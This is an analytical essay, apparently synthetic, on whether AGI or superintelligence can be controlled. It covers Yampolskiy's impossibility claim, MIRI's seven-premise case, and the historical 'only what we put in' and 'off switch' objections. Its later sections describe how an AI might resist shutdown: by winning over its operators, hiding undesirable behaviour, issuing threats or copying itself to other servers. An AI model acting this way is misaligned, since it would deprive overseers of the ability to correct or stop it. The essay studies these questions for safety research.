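# Objections to the Claim That AGI Cannot Be Controlled, and Why They Keep Returning

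## What it means to say that AGI cannot be controlled

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Since the early 1950s, mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have argued that people could not control such machines. Others have answered that a machine does only what its programmers tell it to, that somebody can always cut the power, that a machine would have no reason to take over, or that nobody will build one soon. Judging between the two sides requires first defining the claim, because its defenders do not all mean the same thing by it.

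Most people who say that AGI cannot be controlled are talking about superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, makes the most sweeping version of the claim and deliberately analyses only the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the best-known recent statement of the danger, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that they avoid the term AGI altogether because people disagree so much about its meaning. The argument applies to AGI only through a further claim, that a system at the human level would soon lead to one far above it. A critic who shows that a company could manage a human-level AI much as it manages an employee may therefore well be right, but has not shown that anyone could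 control a superintelligence.

### What counts as control

Control here means people's lasting ability to direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment means making the system's goals match what its makers or users intend. Either can exist without the other. A badly aligned system in a sealed room with a working off switch is under control, at least for now, while a well aligned one might do everything people hoped for but ignore their instructions.

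Writers often conflate a narrow and a wide version of the control problem. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines the narrow "control problem" as how people can stay in control of a superintelligent system, and the wide one as how to make sure that the system turns out well by human standards. Yampolskiy's definition covers both, since it defines the problem as how humanity can remain "safely in control while benefiting" from a superior intelligence.

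Yampolskiy distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a passenger in a self-driving car who says, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger probably wants a restroom and stops at the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at the gym without waiting for a command, because it judges that the passenger would benefit from a workout.

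From the first kind of control to the last, the car makes fewer stupid mistakes and the passenger decides less. Yampolskiy concludes that no arrangement offers both control and safety, since people in charge can give contradictory or malicious orders, and putting an AI in charge takes control away from people. This conclusion depends on a very demanding definition of safety. A driver can steer an ordinary car into a crowd, and nobody infers that cars are uncontrollable. Yampolskiy answers that the stakes differ, and that where the survival of humanity is concerned "there is no such thing as partial safety".

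The example also leaves out a second command. Suppose that on the way to the rest stop the passenger says, "No, I feel sick, stop here." The passenger has control in the sense used here if the car then stops, however freely it interpreted the first request, but not if it drives on because it still selects the rest stop based on its model of the passenger. Researchers use the term "corrigibility" for an AI system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown, and much of the dispute is about whether a superintelligence would have it.

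Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) use "control" more broadly in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They complain that even writers who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control, which they define as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this definition, control comes in degrees, a particular person or group always holds it, and a person can lose it at one level and keep it at a higher one. People might keep control of what they care about, such as their food supply, without directing the AI systems around them. They might also lose it to disruption from AI far below superintelligence, even if no machine is in charge of anything.

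That correction is useful, but whether operators can stop a particular system is a different question, and someone raising an objection can shift from one to the other. Chin and colleagues mention the argument that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it. This argument has some force when applied to economies or history, but it doesn't help an engineer who wants to know whether the shutdown command will work.

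### The impossibility claim and the practical claim

Yampolskiy makes the impossibility claim, which is that no method could ever keep a superintelligence under control. Yudkowsky makes the practical claim, which is that control may be possible in principle but will probably fail with the methods and time available. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades.

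The difference is easy to miss because Yudkowsky has also used the word "impossible". In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky says the word can mean either that there is a mathematical proof from stated axioms or that "I can't see any way to do that". Yudkowsky says there that all of his own uses were of the second sort, while Yampolskiy tries to establish the first. Yudkowsky has argued against the impossibility claim because it covers every possible design for a mind and every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. In the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that none of the case is about anything "being impossible in principle", and imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing simple ideas that work, which we don't have now.

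Yampolskiy argues that superintelligence cannot be controlled permanently. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of opposing views on AI risk, breaks down his argument from one interview into steps. AI systems keep learning, will eventually modify themselves, and will encounter hostile people. To guarantee their safety, developers would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more, which nobody has managed with any complex program. Formal verification, the mathematical checking of code, approaches certainty without reaching it, and a system that rewrites itself can always store part of its code somewhere else. An existential risk also allows no second chance. Permanent control would therefore require a "perpetual safety machine", which Yampolskiy likens to a perpetual motion machine.

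The comparison is too generous to the argument. Physics forbids perpetual motion, whereas all that these steps set against perpetual safety is a poor record with software and the limits of verification. At most they show that nobody can guarantee safety for ever. To get from there to the impossibility claim one has to add that some bug will sooner or later cost people their ability to correct the others, and a system can have plenty of bugs and still stop when its operators tell it to. (Yampolskiy and others also appeal to formal proofs, which need separate treatment.)

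The two claims rest on different grounds, so an objection can defeat one without affecting the other. The common objection that nothing is 100 per cent safe, and that people fly in aeroplanes anyway, counts against Yampolskiy, who holds that anything short of complete safety is insufficient when humanity is at stake. *AGI Ruin* sets the bar only at "a significant chance of there being any survivors", so the objection does not apply to it. Similarly, a proof that a controllable design exists that gave no method for finding it would refute the impossibility claim but leave the practical claim unaffected.

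The reverse is also true. Yudkowsky once said that with 200 years to work on the problem, and no penalty for failing, he would feel very relaxed about humanity's chances of eventually solving it. A treaty that secured those 200 years would remove much of the basis for the practical claim but would not affect Yampolskiy's. Only a demonstration that people can keep a superintelligence under control would refute both.

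### From Turing's lecture to the 2025 book

The worry that machines will take control is older than the computer. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early ideas on the subject, starts with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 predicted that machines would come to hold supremacy over the world and called for their destruction. Alan Turing returned to Butler's idea in a 1951 lecture, *Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory*. He expected that once machines began to think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Turing inferred that the machines would take control from their greater ability, without discussing what they would be aiming at.

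In 1959, according to lukeprog, the mathematician I. J. Good described a machine that could design a better machine, which would design a better one still. Good said this "explosion" would lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race depending on how the machines handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. Norbert Wiener made a similar point about machine purposes in 1960. In his best-known version, from 1965, Good called the first "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* quotes this passage.

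*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) introduced one of the central arguments for the danger of AGI, but it also urged people to build such a machine soon. Its abstract begins with the claim that human survival "depends on the early construction" of an ultraintelligent machine.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was the first book to bring this case to a wide public. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would be hard to control and might take over the world to accomplish its goals. He divided the possible remedies into those that limit what the system can do and those that shape what it is trying to do. In a paper that first circulated in 2020, Yampolskiy objected that researchers had been assuming the control problem has a solution, though nobody had published a proof, or even a rigorous argument, that it does. This is a fair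 complaint about the literature, but the lack of a proof that something is possible is no evidence that it is impossible.

The current practical case that AGI cannot be controlled dates from 2025. It appears in MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay published on the institute's website in February, and in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published in September. MIRI describes the essay as independent of the book, but their reasoning is largely the same. Unlike the older arguments, which concerned thinking machines in general, both concern machines built by deep learning, the method behind current AI. The book's thesis applies to a superintelligence made with "anything remotely like current techniques".

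### The practical case as numbered premises

Neither text lays out its argument as a formal list. Put in order, it comes to seven premises.

1. **AI progress does not stop at the human level, and if the work continues someone will build a superintelligence.** MIRI points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that went in three days from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing better than any human. Transistors also switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AI that can do AI research would speed up the making of its successors.

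2. **A superintelligence will pursue goals.** "Goal" here describes behaviour and implies no feelings. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans to suit whatever its opponent does and never stops playing to win. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long period is essentially the same thing as behaving in this way, so that developers who want the one will get the other.

3. **With present methods, those goals will not be the ones its makers intend.** Developers do not write a modern AI system line by line. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can read the resulting goals off the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, and ended up with people who crave ice cream. The premise also assumes the orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence can go with almost any final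 goal.

4. **A system with the wrong goals will resist correction and shutdown, and will gather resources.** Nearly any goal is easier to reach for a system that is still running, still has that goal and is well supplied. This is the thesis of instrumental convergence.

5. **Developers have to succeed on the first critical try.** Tests on a system too weak to take over do not reveal what a stronger one would do when it could. MIRI likens such tests to judging whether someone would abuse power by handing them power in a board game while they know that you are watching.

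6. **In a conflict, the superintelligence would win.** As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people do, and so get through about two hundred years of scientific thinking in a week.

7. **Nobody will solve these problems in time unless governments halt the work.** MIRI could easily see alignment taking several generations of researchers, and judges that the companies are not approaching it seriously.

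The conclusion is that people will lose control. MIRI goes further and puts the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not step in soon. This further claim depends on the premise that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would leave no room for people, because it would put the planet's matter and energy to other uses. A critic who argues that a superintelligence might find it worthwhile to trade with people, or simply let them be, is disputing extinction, but people would still lose control. Yampolskiy says that losing control does not necessarily mean an existential risk.

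Each of the familiar objections denies something different.

| Objection | What it denies |
|---|---|
| A machine does only what people put into it | Premise 3, sometimes premise 2 |
| We can switch it off | Premise 6, sometimes premise 4 |
| An AI would have no wish to take over | Premises 2 and 4 |
| Such AI is impossible, or far away | Premise 1 if impossible, premise 7 if merely far away |
| Control is ordinary engineering | Premises 3 and 5 |
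| The impossibility proofs do not apply to real systems | None of the seven; the target is the impossibility claim |

The argument needs all seven premises, so a critic can weaken the conclusion without refuting any of them. If each premise has a 90 per cent probability, given that the earlier ones are true, the conclusion has a probability of 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, one would need to be about 98.5 per cent sure of each premise, and surer still if the conclusion is extinction. This calculation is crude because it leaves out ways of losing control that bypass one of the premises, which Chin and colleagues suggest are possible. Even 48 per cent is not reassuring. But the calculation shows how two people can agree on most of the argument and reach very different conclusions. Kraus, who finds the book's case intriguing but unproven, is unsure how hard alignment is, whether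 a misaligned system would succeed in taking over, and what will happen in the years before anyone builds one.

### Repeated, refined and settled objections

When someone repeats an objection after a reply, three terms help to tell whether they have a good reason.

An objection is repeated when someone states it again without answering the reply already given to it. By 1970 Good had heard the suggestion that people should stand ready to cut an ultraintelligent machine's power supply. Good replied, in a passage lukeprog quotes, that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, pick older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Anyone who proposes the off switch today without explaining why the people in charge of it would stay independent of the machine's advice is repeating the objection. The objection may still be right,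 since Good's reply may be a poor one, but repeating the objection gives no reason to reject the reply.

A refined objection adds something that the earlier reply does not cover. Many critics expect developers to use each generation of AI to make the next one safe. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI which people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus renews the objection by asking why the break between the two should be so clean. If abilities grow gradually, methods that worked on one generation might carry over to the next, and a reply that assumes a sharp threshold does not address that possibility. An advocate who answers Kraus by restating the point about regimes is also repeating an argument instead of refining it.

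An objection is settled when a reply answers its strongest form with premises or evidence that its holders accept. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1962, Good recalls a cliché of early computing conferences, that a computer "will do only what it is programmed to do". This could mean that a program cannot produce anything its programmers would not have thought of themselves. Good answered with a machine's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle AOB, with OA equal to OB, are equal. The proof treats AOB and BOA, the same triangle read in opposite directions, as two triangles and observes that they are congruent. Good reported that some of the machine proofs were better than those the programmers would have produced. Anyone who knows school geometry can check this one, so it is the kind of evidence the objectors accept, and it settles the objection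 on that reading. But the cliché could also mean that a machine's purposes still come from the people who built it, whatever proofs it finds, and the triangle proof does not address that reading.

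## The objection that a machine does only what people put into it

The conference cliché that Good recalled in 1962 was already more than a century old. Good's triangle answers it as a claim about results but not about purposes. An objector can still say that whatever a machine comes up with, it is working towards ends that people gave it, so people remain in charge. Someone who argues this way denies either that an AI system will end up with aims its makers did not intend (premise 3) or that it has aims at all (premise 2). For most of the objection's history, both sides did not distinguish results from purposes, and several of the best-known replies deal only with results.

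### From Butler to Turing

Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country that has destroyed its machines. The narrator translates the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants to do so. Its author considers a version of the objection, that however well machines come to hear and speak, they will do so for our benefit, because people scrap any machine that stops being useful. He answers that a servant can gradually become a master. He says people have come to rely on machines so heavily that they would suffer terribly without them, and many already spend their lives tending them. A second writer defends machines as extra limbs, arguing that a man digging with a spade has a longer forearm. The Erewhonians sided with the first writer and destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years.

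The limb theory fits a spade, which moves only while somebody moves it, much better than it fits a machine that keeps running after its owner lets go. It also doesn't address the treatise's main argument, which is about dependence and would hold even if no machine had a purpose.

Most later versions of the objection descend from a remark by Ada Lovelace. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Lovelace was trying to temper excitement about what the engine might discover, not discussing danger. Her remark is reassuring about control only if we also assume that people who know how to order a machine to do something know what the result will be.

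Turing attacked that extra step in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He first asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work was more than the growth of a seed planted by teaching. *Value Alignment, Fair Play, and the Rights of Service Robots* (2018) discusses a 1947 lecture in which he made a similar argument. He compared a mathematician's training to putting instruction tables into a machine, and argued that since even trained people seldom contribute much that is new, it is unfair to demand more of machines. In the 1950 paper, Turing also reported that machines frequently surprised him, usually because he had worked out what to expect too hastily and made a mistake. He thought people who say machines cannot surprise us were assuming that anyone who knows a fact instantly knows everything that follows from it. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page and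 determine which positions are won, but players have spent centuries trying to work out which positions those are.

*Taking Turing by Surprise?* (2018) calls Turing's reply "a bit quick", partly because the word "surprise" is ambiguous. Somebody who forgets what they typed in will be surprised by the answer, but the machine deserves no credit for originality. Turing's reply is therefore a weak defence of machine creativity, though this weakness hardly matters for control. If a chemical plant does something unexpected, its operator is in trouble whether the cause was a brilliant controller or the operator's own arithmetic error.

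Turing's best answer comes later in the same paper, where he proposes building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly by reward and punishment. He expected that its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He added that Lovelace's dictum seems strange when applied to such a machine. Within ten years, people had a machine of this kind to argue about.

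### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

On 6 May 1960 the journal *Science* printed a lecture that Norbert Wiener had given in Chicago the previous December. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, treats the lecture as the start of a new way of thinking about people and machines. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, begins with the objection, which he attributes to "the man in the street": nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it. He observes that people infer from this that a man-made machine must always stay open to human interference and to a change of policy, and that many had used this inference to dismiss Butler. Wiener rejects the whole attitude and points out that Butler's machines had only power, while those of 1960 also had some degree of thinking and communication.

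He starts with speed. People may well be able to understand any machine sooner or later, but they may not manage it before the machine has finished its task. A driver who reacts too slowly has already hit the wall. (From this Wiener concludes that people may not know when to switch a machine off, which bears on the next objection.)

His main evidence is programs that play checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing program gives a fixed weight to each feature of a position, such as the number of pieces or their mobility, and plays the move with the highest total. A learning program also stops from time to time, reviews the record of earlier games to work out which weights would have fitted the won games better than the lost ones, and then plays on with the new weights. According to Wiener, after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed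 them, though still clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent. He concludes that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

That is too strong. The programmer who lost to his checkers program could no longer foresee its play, but he could still direct it, rewrite it, wipe its weights or stop it as easily as before. All the program could do was choose a move.

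Wiener's other argument applies even to machines that are neither clever nor original. He recalls W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as consolation from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. The magic in such tales grants wishes literally, and machines carry out their programs in the same way. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity can bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's gravest example is a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. It would have to learn from war games, since nobody can give it experience of real nuclear wars. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points in a war that the country does not survive. Wiener concludes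 that anyone who uses a machine too fast to interrupt had better make certain that they have given it the purpose "which we really desire" and not an imitation. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018) presents this passage as an early description of what AI ethicists now call the value alignment problem.

In this warning, Wiener accepts much of the claim he began by rejecting. In the bottle factory, people do put the purpose into the machine, and doing so causes the trouble.

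Arthur Samuel, an IBM researcher who wrote the best-known checkers program, answered Wiener in *Science* on 16 September, using Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes his reply: "Wiener, to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". In a passage excerpted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel says that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Any intentions it seems to show, he says, are the programmer's, specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. He argues that anyone who believes otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

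In this passage, Samuel does fairly answer one of Wiener's arguments. Wiener had compared the intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave who must often have dominated a less intelligent Roman master, and had said that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together. The comparison works only if the machine, like the slave, has wishes of its own, and Wiener's article gives no reason to think it would.

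On originality, though, Samuel repeats the slogan that Wiener had quoted and argued against. His remark about subsidiary intentions refines it by explaining how a program can make moves that nobody foresaw while still serving an end that somebody chose. Every surprising move in a game of checkers, for example, is an attempt to win. But the same account fits the bottle factory. The owner specifies maximum output, and the machine uses rules that the programmer supplied to derive the subsidiary intentions of buying more glass, running at night and filling the warehouse. All of these trace back to a human instruction, and the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel's denial that machines have a will answers Wiener's tale of the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who has vowed to kill the fisherman, but not his tale of the monkey's paw, which has no will.

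Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, accepted Samuel's last alternative without embarrassment, saying that people are programmed as well. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports their view that genes program a man at birth, and that his talents afterwards depend on how he absorbs and uses life's inputs. One can take Wiener's warning seriously without agreeing with them, since a badly specified purpose will do damage whether or not people have free will.

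### What the two men said afterwards

By 1964 Wiener was saying things that Samuel could have accepted. When an interviewer in U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?* asked whether machines might declare war and doom mankind, he answered, "If we let them", and added that they obviously would not unless people created a setup in which they would. If people ended up less intelligent than their machines, he said, that would be suicide, not assassination. He still insisted that a criterion for winning a war must be what people really want, not "a formalization of what you want". Both men held that the purposes came from people, but only Samuel found this reassuring.

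Samuel's view hardly changed. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Two years later he gave Burck the fullest surviving defence of his position outside *Science*. He agreed that the checkers program now beat him consistently, but said this was only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in seconds a "detailed but unimaginative" analysis that would take a man years. He expected programs that would modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and even design and construct a more powerful machine. But he said that no program could do these things until a person had shown it how, which would require people to understand more than they already did. He concluded that man, as the originator, would "necessarily be on top".

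This is a better argument than the slogan, because it gives a reason why people would keep up: the makers' understanding has to grow before the machine's abilities can. It is also open to refutation, and Samuel told Burck where to look. People might one day build a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of them. Researchers were already experimenting with artificial neural networks, among them Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, whose connections grew stronger automatically after a successful response. Samuel put the chance of a reasonable copy of the brain at about that of every American having a coronary on the same night, because nobody knew enough about how its cells connect. Burck adds an estimate that the parts alone would cost more than $1 quintillion. (At the prices he gives, 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, 10 billion cells with 100 connections each come to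 roughly $10 billion.)

In 1981 P. R. Masani, a mathematician at Pittsburgh, asked Samuel to comment on an older paper by Wiener, *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Samuel (1981) praises it as level-headed and contrasts it with the 1960 article, in which he finds "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". In 1952, as Samuel quotes him, Wiener believed that the threat from machines came not from any independent will or purpose but from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel judges that "the conclusion is still valid". In a draft, he writes that those who follow Wiener's later view do science a disservice by "flaying the computer for man's failings".

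Samuel keeps Wiener's early conclusion even though he rejects the reason for it. He says Wiener was calm in 1952 because Wiener thought the computer would always be severely limited, being so much bulkier and simpler than the brain. Samuel then explains that this was no longer true, since a million circuit elements would soon fit on a chip a centimetre square and computers already worked a million times faster than the brain. He also says that Wiener's fears had proved largely unjustified. That was a fair comment on the computers of 1981, but hardly any of them had been left to pursue a broad purpose faster than people could intervene.

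Wiener's two positions are closer than Samuel makes them. The bottle factory could fairly be called a machine that embodies our own stupidities. Wiener had also been uneasy before 1952. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that the new machines turned the dominance by machines that Butler had described into an immediate and "non-metaphorical problem" (quoted in *On the history of Ludwig von Bertalanffy's "General Systemology"*). He was thinking mainly of mechanical slaves competing with human workers.

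### What training by example changes

For a long time, Samuel's description fit most of the field. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that the approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s were not based on statistics or probability. Researchers worked out how an expert or a logician would solve a problem and wrote the method down as rules. When such a program did something odd, a patient programmer could usually find the line responsible.

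Samuel's own program was already a step away from this. It scored a position by a sum of the form

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + …

where each x measured a feature of the board and each w was the weight given to it. Samuel chose the list of features and the program adjusted the weights, so that the ideas about checkers came from a person and the machine found out how much each one mattered. He held one weight fixed, that of piece advantage, because the program needed something to aim at and the player with more pieces usually wins. That was a purpose put into a machine by its programmer, and it was a stand-in for the purpose he had in mind. The program sometimes got worse with practice. In their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto suggest as one explanation that it had drifted into ways of scoring that were consistent with each other but had little to do with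 winning.

A modern neural network has weights too, up to trillions of them, but it learns its features in training as well, instead of getting a list of them from people. To make a language model, developers feed the network a stretch of text, compare its guess at the next word with the actual next word, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over trillions of words, then make the same kind of small shifts using examples of good answers and scores for the network's own answers. The developers choose the text, the examples and the scoring method, but they do not write the rules by which the finished system picks its words, and they mostly do not know what those rules are.

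This breaks the link Samuel relied on in 1964, when he thought that nobody could build something like a brain without first understanding how the connections should run. Training finds a set of connections that works before anyone understands it, and they may never understand it. Samuel also told Burck that instructing a machine to be intelligent seemed to take a higher order of intelligence, or at least of understanding, than the machine would have. But the programmers of AlphaGo Zero could not play Go at anything like its level.

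Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed in 2022 that a system's purpose, like its results, can differ from what its makers intended. They trained a system to play a simple video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, and during training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran straight past it to the right-hand end.

The bottle-factory explanation does not apply here, because the researchers had specified the right thing. They rewarded the system for getting the coin and for nothing else. But the levels they supplied fitted "get the coin" and "go right" equally well, and the system learned something closer to "go right". The researchers did not intend this aim and would have had no reason to suspect it if they had not moved the coin, though one can say they put it in, because they built the levels. Samuel's formula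 does not cover "go right", since it covers only intentions that a programmer "specified in advance" and others derived from them by the programmer's rules.

The experiment used a small system in a toy world, and the problem was easy to fix by varying the coin's position. The result shows that what people put into a system can differ from what they meant to put in, even when they state their goal correctly, but it doesn't establish how often or how badly that happens in large systems.

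### The view that AI is only a tool

Today the objection is usually that AI is a tool, and a tool has no aims except those of its makers and users. The issue of U.S. News & World Report that carried Wiener's interview also quoted Robert Fano, an MIT engineer, who compared the computer to a knife, which is dangerous in irresponsible hands but which nobody would think of banning. *Integrations between Autonomous Systems and Modern Computing Techniques*, a review from 2019, concedes that machines will outperform the human brain but holds that even a fully autonomous system needs a human to "assign its mission". It says that the mission reflects human needs, which come from human desires, and attributes this difference between people and machines to consciousness, which machines lack. An essay in The American Scholar, under a heading taken from Lovelace, says that the computer cannot think and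 is valuable for that reason, because it "preserves our thoughts in executable form".

This view is stronger than its critics tend to admit. A machine has no hunger, no childhood and no ancestors that had to fight for food. Everything in it came from hardware that people built, data that people collected and a score that people defined, so anyone who says it will have foreign aims needs to explain where they would come from. The argument from surprise doesn't explain this. A chess program makes moves that no grandmaster would have found, but all of them are aimed at winning, and an AI system that discovers a drug by an unheard-of route has still discovered the drug that somebody asked for. The tool view also guards against companies shifting blame, since a company whose product does harm may find it convenient to talk as though the product had decided to.

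The objection is right that people are to blame for what a machine does, but that does not make the machine controllable. If a car's brakes fail, the manufacturer is responsible, but the car still does not stop. Samuel complained about flaying the computer for man's failings, but a human failing built into a fast enough machine can be as hard to correct as a will of the machine's own.

The knife is a poor comparison for the reasons Butler and Wiener gave. It does nothing unless a hand moves it. A person who gives an AI agent a task and goes to lunch has assigned a mission, as the 2019 review requires, but the agent's choices during lunch depend on its training as well as on the wording of the request. Ulric Neisser, a psychologist whom Burck quotes, started from the tool view's own premise. He warned that although we expect a human decision maker to do the right thing in unexpected circumstances,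 a computer that holds only what its programmer put in can be relied on only in situations the programmer anticipated. Modern systems handle unanticipated situations far better than the computers of Neisser's time did, by going beyond anything their developers spelled out.

It is not even clear who the makers are. In 1964 Newell and Simon imagined a computer with a very large program that many programmers had contributed to independently over a long period, and that could modify itself from experience. They thought its behaviour might eventually become rich enough to count as creative. The makers of a language model are harder to identify, because its training text comes from millions of people, most of whom did not know they were contributing. Their intentions conflict with one another and with those of the company that trains the model. So a system's aim could come entirely from people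 even though nobody in charge of the system shares it.

The objection fails if it means that machines cannot produce anything their programmers did not foresee. Good's triangle and Samuel's checkers program are evidence against it that its proponents accept, and Samuel himself granted that his program beat him. If the objection means only that everything in a machine traces back to something people did, it is true but not reassuring, because the £200 in the story also traces back to a wish.

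A weaker form of the objection survives, which is that an AI system's aims still come from human intentions, even when its behaviour surprises everyone. Nothing in the history from Butler to the coin experiment refutes this for AI systems in general. Developers select for systems that do what people ask and retrain the ones that don't, and a system trained on human writing may learn what people mean as well as what they say. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that nobody writes a modern system's goals by hand, but that isn't enough to refute the claim, because parents do not write their children's characters by hand either. MIRI would reply that a child starts with a human brain, which shapes much of its character, while a network starts with random numbers. How much of what people intend ends up in the system's aims therefore depends on training, and neither side can determine it from the fact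 that people built the machine.

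## The objection that we can switch it off

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Alan Turing mentioned the simplest safeguard against machines that think better than people do. He said we might keep them subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes this remark at the start of its mathematical study of the idea. Turing's point was that even if the method worked, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled", so he did not offer it as reassurance.

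Many people since have found this objection reassuring, with some reason. It doesn't depend on any theory about a machine's goals. Computers need electricity and sit in buildings that people own, and operators stop them every day, whatever programs they are running. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) accepts that people can switch off MuZero, a game-playing program made by DeepMind. MuZero has no information about people's ability to shut it down and cannot stop them from doing so, so whether it stops depends only on what people want. Someone who expects this to stay true of far more capable systems rejects premise 6, that a superintelligence would win a conflict. Expecting a machine to let itself be stopped means rejecting premise 4, that it would resist.

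Critics of the objection give three replies, often without distinguishing them. People may not notice in time that they need the switch. The system may resist being switched off. Or society may depend on the system so heavily that nobody is willing to stop it. Each could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Whether people would notice in time

Wiener answered the objection in his 1960 article without assuming that the machine would resist. When a machine processes incoming data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the people in charge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves may be sound but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. He also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to carry water and cannot stop it. If the boy had had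 to look up the spell to stop it in his master's books, Wiener wrote, he might have drowned before he found it.

This reply does not assume that the machine is intelligent or has aims of its own. It depends on how long a harmful process takes to become irreversible, and how long people take to detect it, agree on what it is and act. Engineers can measure or estimate both times for a particular system. If the harm becomes irreversible before people act, the switch cannot prevent it, even if it works perfectly.

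An objector can answer that the switch could be automatic, like a fuse, which cuts the current without anyone having to notice smoke. This strengthens the objection, since Wiener was thinking of a person at the switch, and automatic cut-outs can act much faster than any machine's worst effects. But a cut-out protects only against dangers that somebody foresaw. Engineers made fuses respond to current because they already knew what an overload looks like. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have fitted a cut-out that stopped the line when the warehouse was full, if he had thought of it.

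They also assume that the danger will be visible. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) lists hiding undesirable behaviour among the ways a system could avoid shutdown. If a system does that, people miss the danger because the system is working against them, so the critic needs evidence of resistance as well as of speed.

### Why a system might resist

The usual reason for expecting resistance is instrumental convergence. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, summarizes it as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Resistance need not involve force. Good's machine won over its own operators without touching the power supply. Thornley adds that a system could make threats, copy itself to other servers or put up a decoy button.

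In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues asked whether engineers could remove the incentive to resist shutdown. They require a corrigible system to meet at least four conditions. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or switch it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them. And it preserves the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

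Some people think that trying to design a corrigible machine, one that accepts correction and shutdown, is incoherent. If the machine can get round anything, they say, no clever design will hold it, and if it can't, an ordinary switch will do. But corrigibility is about what a system would do with its abilities, so greater ability does not automatically defeat it. A machine could also be capable of preventing people from switching it off without being able to get round every safeguard.

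Soares and colleagues studied a simplified version of the problem. They imagined a system that scores every outcome and takes the action with the highest expected score. The score depends on how well the system does its task, but if somebody presses the shutdown button, it depends instead on whether the system shuts down. The designers have to decide how many points shutting down should earn.

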